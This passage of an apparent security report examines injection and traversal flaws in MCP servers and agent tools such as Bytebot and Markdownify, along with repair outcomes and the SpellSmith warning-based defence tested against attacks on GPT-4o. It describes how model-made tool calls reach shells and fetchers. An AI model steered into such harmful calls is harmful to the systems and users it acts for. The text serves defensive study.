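**Shell commands.** Bytebot, a popular program that lets a model operate a computer, has a file-writing tool that inserted the file's path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights. Confining the path to a folder to prevent path traversal would not have been enough, because a path inside the right folder can still contain characters that a shell treats as instructions. Writing the file with an ordinary library function would remove the shell, but the path would still need a check for traversal. Bytebot ran inside a container, a kind of sandbox, so an attacker would have gained full control of the container but not automatically of the whole machine.

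The server context-sync partly protected its shell command by putting double quotation marks around the path. That works for a path with spaces, but a quotation mark in the path ends the quoted part early, just as the apostrophe in O'Brien ended the text in the keyboard shop's query. Passing the path as one item in a list of arguments avoids the problem. The same change would also work for aws-mcp-server, which let a shell interpret part of a value as a command too.

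Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to Markdown, originally checked only that the address wasn't empty, so it could be used to fetch pages from inside the server's own network (CVE-2025-5276). The developer then required the scheme to be `http` or `https` and blocked hosts that were private addresses. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, report that this repair was insufficient because it inherited the weaknesses of the code it was based on. The published repair also checks the host as written, then passes the original address to the code that fetches the page. A more complete repair would check the numerical address and connect to that same address.

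### Repairs, and getting people to install them

Other MCP servers besides Markdownify have needed a second repair. Shi and colleagues collected 53 disclosed flaws in 45 MCP servers and examined the repairs for 41 of them. In 19 cases the developers switched to a safer way of doing the same thing, and in 17 they cleaned or restricted the input. Three repairs removed the feature and two isolated it. Four of the 41 flaws were still exploitable after repair. The study doesn't report which kinds of repair failed, so it can't confirm that replacing a dangerous function works better than cleaning its input.

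On average, repairs took 37 days and changed about 204 lines of code, although a few large rewrites could account for much of the line count. Flaws that were still unrepaired when the study ended had been public for an average of 92 days.

A repair protects only the systems on which it is installed. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 publicly reachable language-model services and found that 45.6% had at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw. That figure covers flaws of all kinds, including many unrelated to model output. Some servers will never receive a repair. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned servers because those servers appear in their training data.

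Shi and colleagues propose SpellSmith, a stopgap program for servers that are hard to repair. It rewrites each tool's description to include warnings about dangerous arguments, then has the model reconsider each call before making it. They tested it with GPT-4o on 792 attacks based on the disclosed flaws. Without SpellSmith, 63.9% of the attacks succeeded at least once; with it, one did.

That is a large improvement, but the vulnerable code stays in place, so any harmful call the model still makes will work. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the benchmark contains no harmless requests, so it doesn't show how often the model would refuse legitimate work. One result suggests that the model responded largely to the presence of a warning. Before the reconsideration step, a warning about the wrong kind of flaw reduced the success rate to 12.8%, while a general warning reduced it only to 28.4%.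 A warning in a description is therefore worth adding to a server that can't be changed, but, as a rule in a prompt, it offers no guarantee.

### How selection shapes the evidence

The four collections of flaws in MCP servers and agents give very different pictures of which faults are common:

| Collection | Flaws | Command injection | Path traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP's flaws with CVE numbers | 67 | 51% | 36% |
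| Shi and colleagues' disclosed flaws | 53 | 51% | 17% |
| OpenClaw's advisories | 446 | 7% | 7% |
| ToFu's flaws | 253 | 1% | 25% |

Command injection makes up half of one collection and almost none of another. VIPER-MCP looked for only three kinds of flaw, so each was bound to make up a large share. ToFu examined the output of every tool it ran, which helps explain why unescaped text dominates its results. It also checked for unsafe SQL, but none of the 253 flaws it found was an SQL injection. This may be weak evidence of how well the servers handle SQL, since many need a database or a login that the test machine didn't have.

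These audits miss some flaws. VIPER-MCP doesn't test whether a user is allowed to see a record, so it would have passed the chatbot that gave out other customers' orders. Most audits also test one tool at a time. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some flaws exist only when tools are combined, because one tool saves a value that another later uses. The keyboard shop's monthly report would have a similar fault if it put a stored name directly into the text of a new query.

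Disclosures have a different bias, because somebody has to find the flaw, report it and persuade others that it matters. Command injection is easy to demonstrate, since a command either runs or doesn't, and the result is often serious enough to get a CVE number. A refund of the wrong amount might lead to a complaint and a correction, but no security advisory. This may be why value errors, which were so common in the experiments with order forms and documents, hardly appear in the public catalogues.

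Disclosures show why a fault occurred, which an audit's total of 64 path traversals doesn't. In the cases of lanhu-mcp and context-sync, the programmer had a particular kind of value in mind and wrote code that worked for it. The causes match what the parsing rules predict. Bytebot's path became dangerous when it reached a shell, and DeepSeek's reply when it reached a page. Markdownify's second attempt had roughly the right check but didn't apply it to the connection itself. None of these faults required the model to produce something that no programmer had seen before.

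The agreement is real but somewhat weaker than it looks, because the researchers knew the theory when they designed their searches. VIPER-MCP searches for values that reach a dangerous function without a suitable check, so every flaw it reports will have that form. The OpenClaw advisories are better evidence because many people reported them, and Zhang and colleagues classified them afterwards. The advisories include injections and path faults, but authorisation faults are also prominent, which suggests that a list of sinks and their special characters covers only part of what needs checking.

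Neither kind of evidence allows a direct comparison between checks at each sink and a general filter. Suppose 900 applications pass arguments as a list and have no command injections, while 100 build shell strings behind a filter and 30 of those have a flaw. The public record would contain only the 30 flaws. It would look the same if 10,000 applications used the filter and 30 had a flaw, although the failure rate would be 0.3% instead of 30%. To distinguish these cases, an audit would have to record which defence each program uses, including the programs without a flaw. Shi and colleagues come closest by recording how developers repaired each server, but they started from servers that had already failed.
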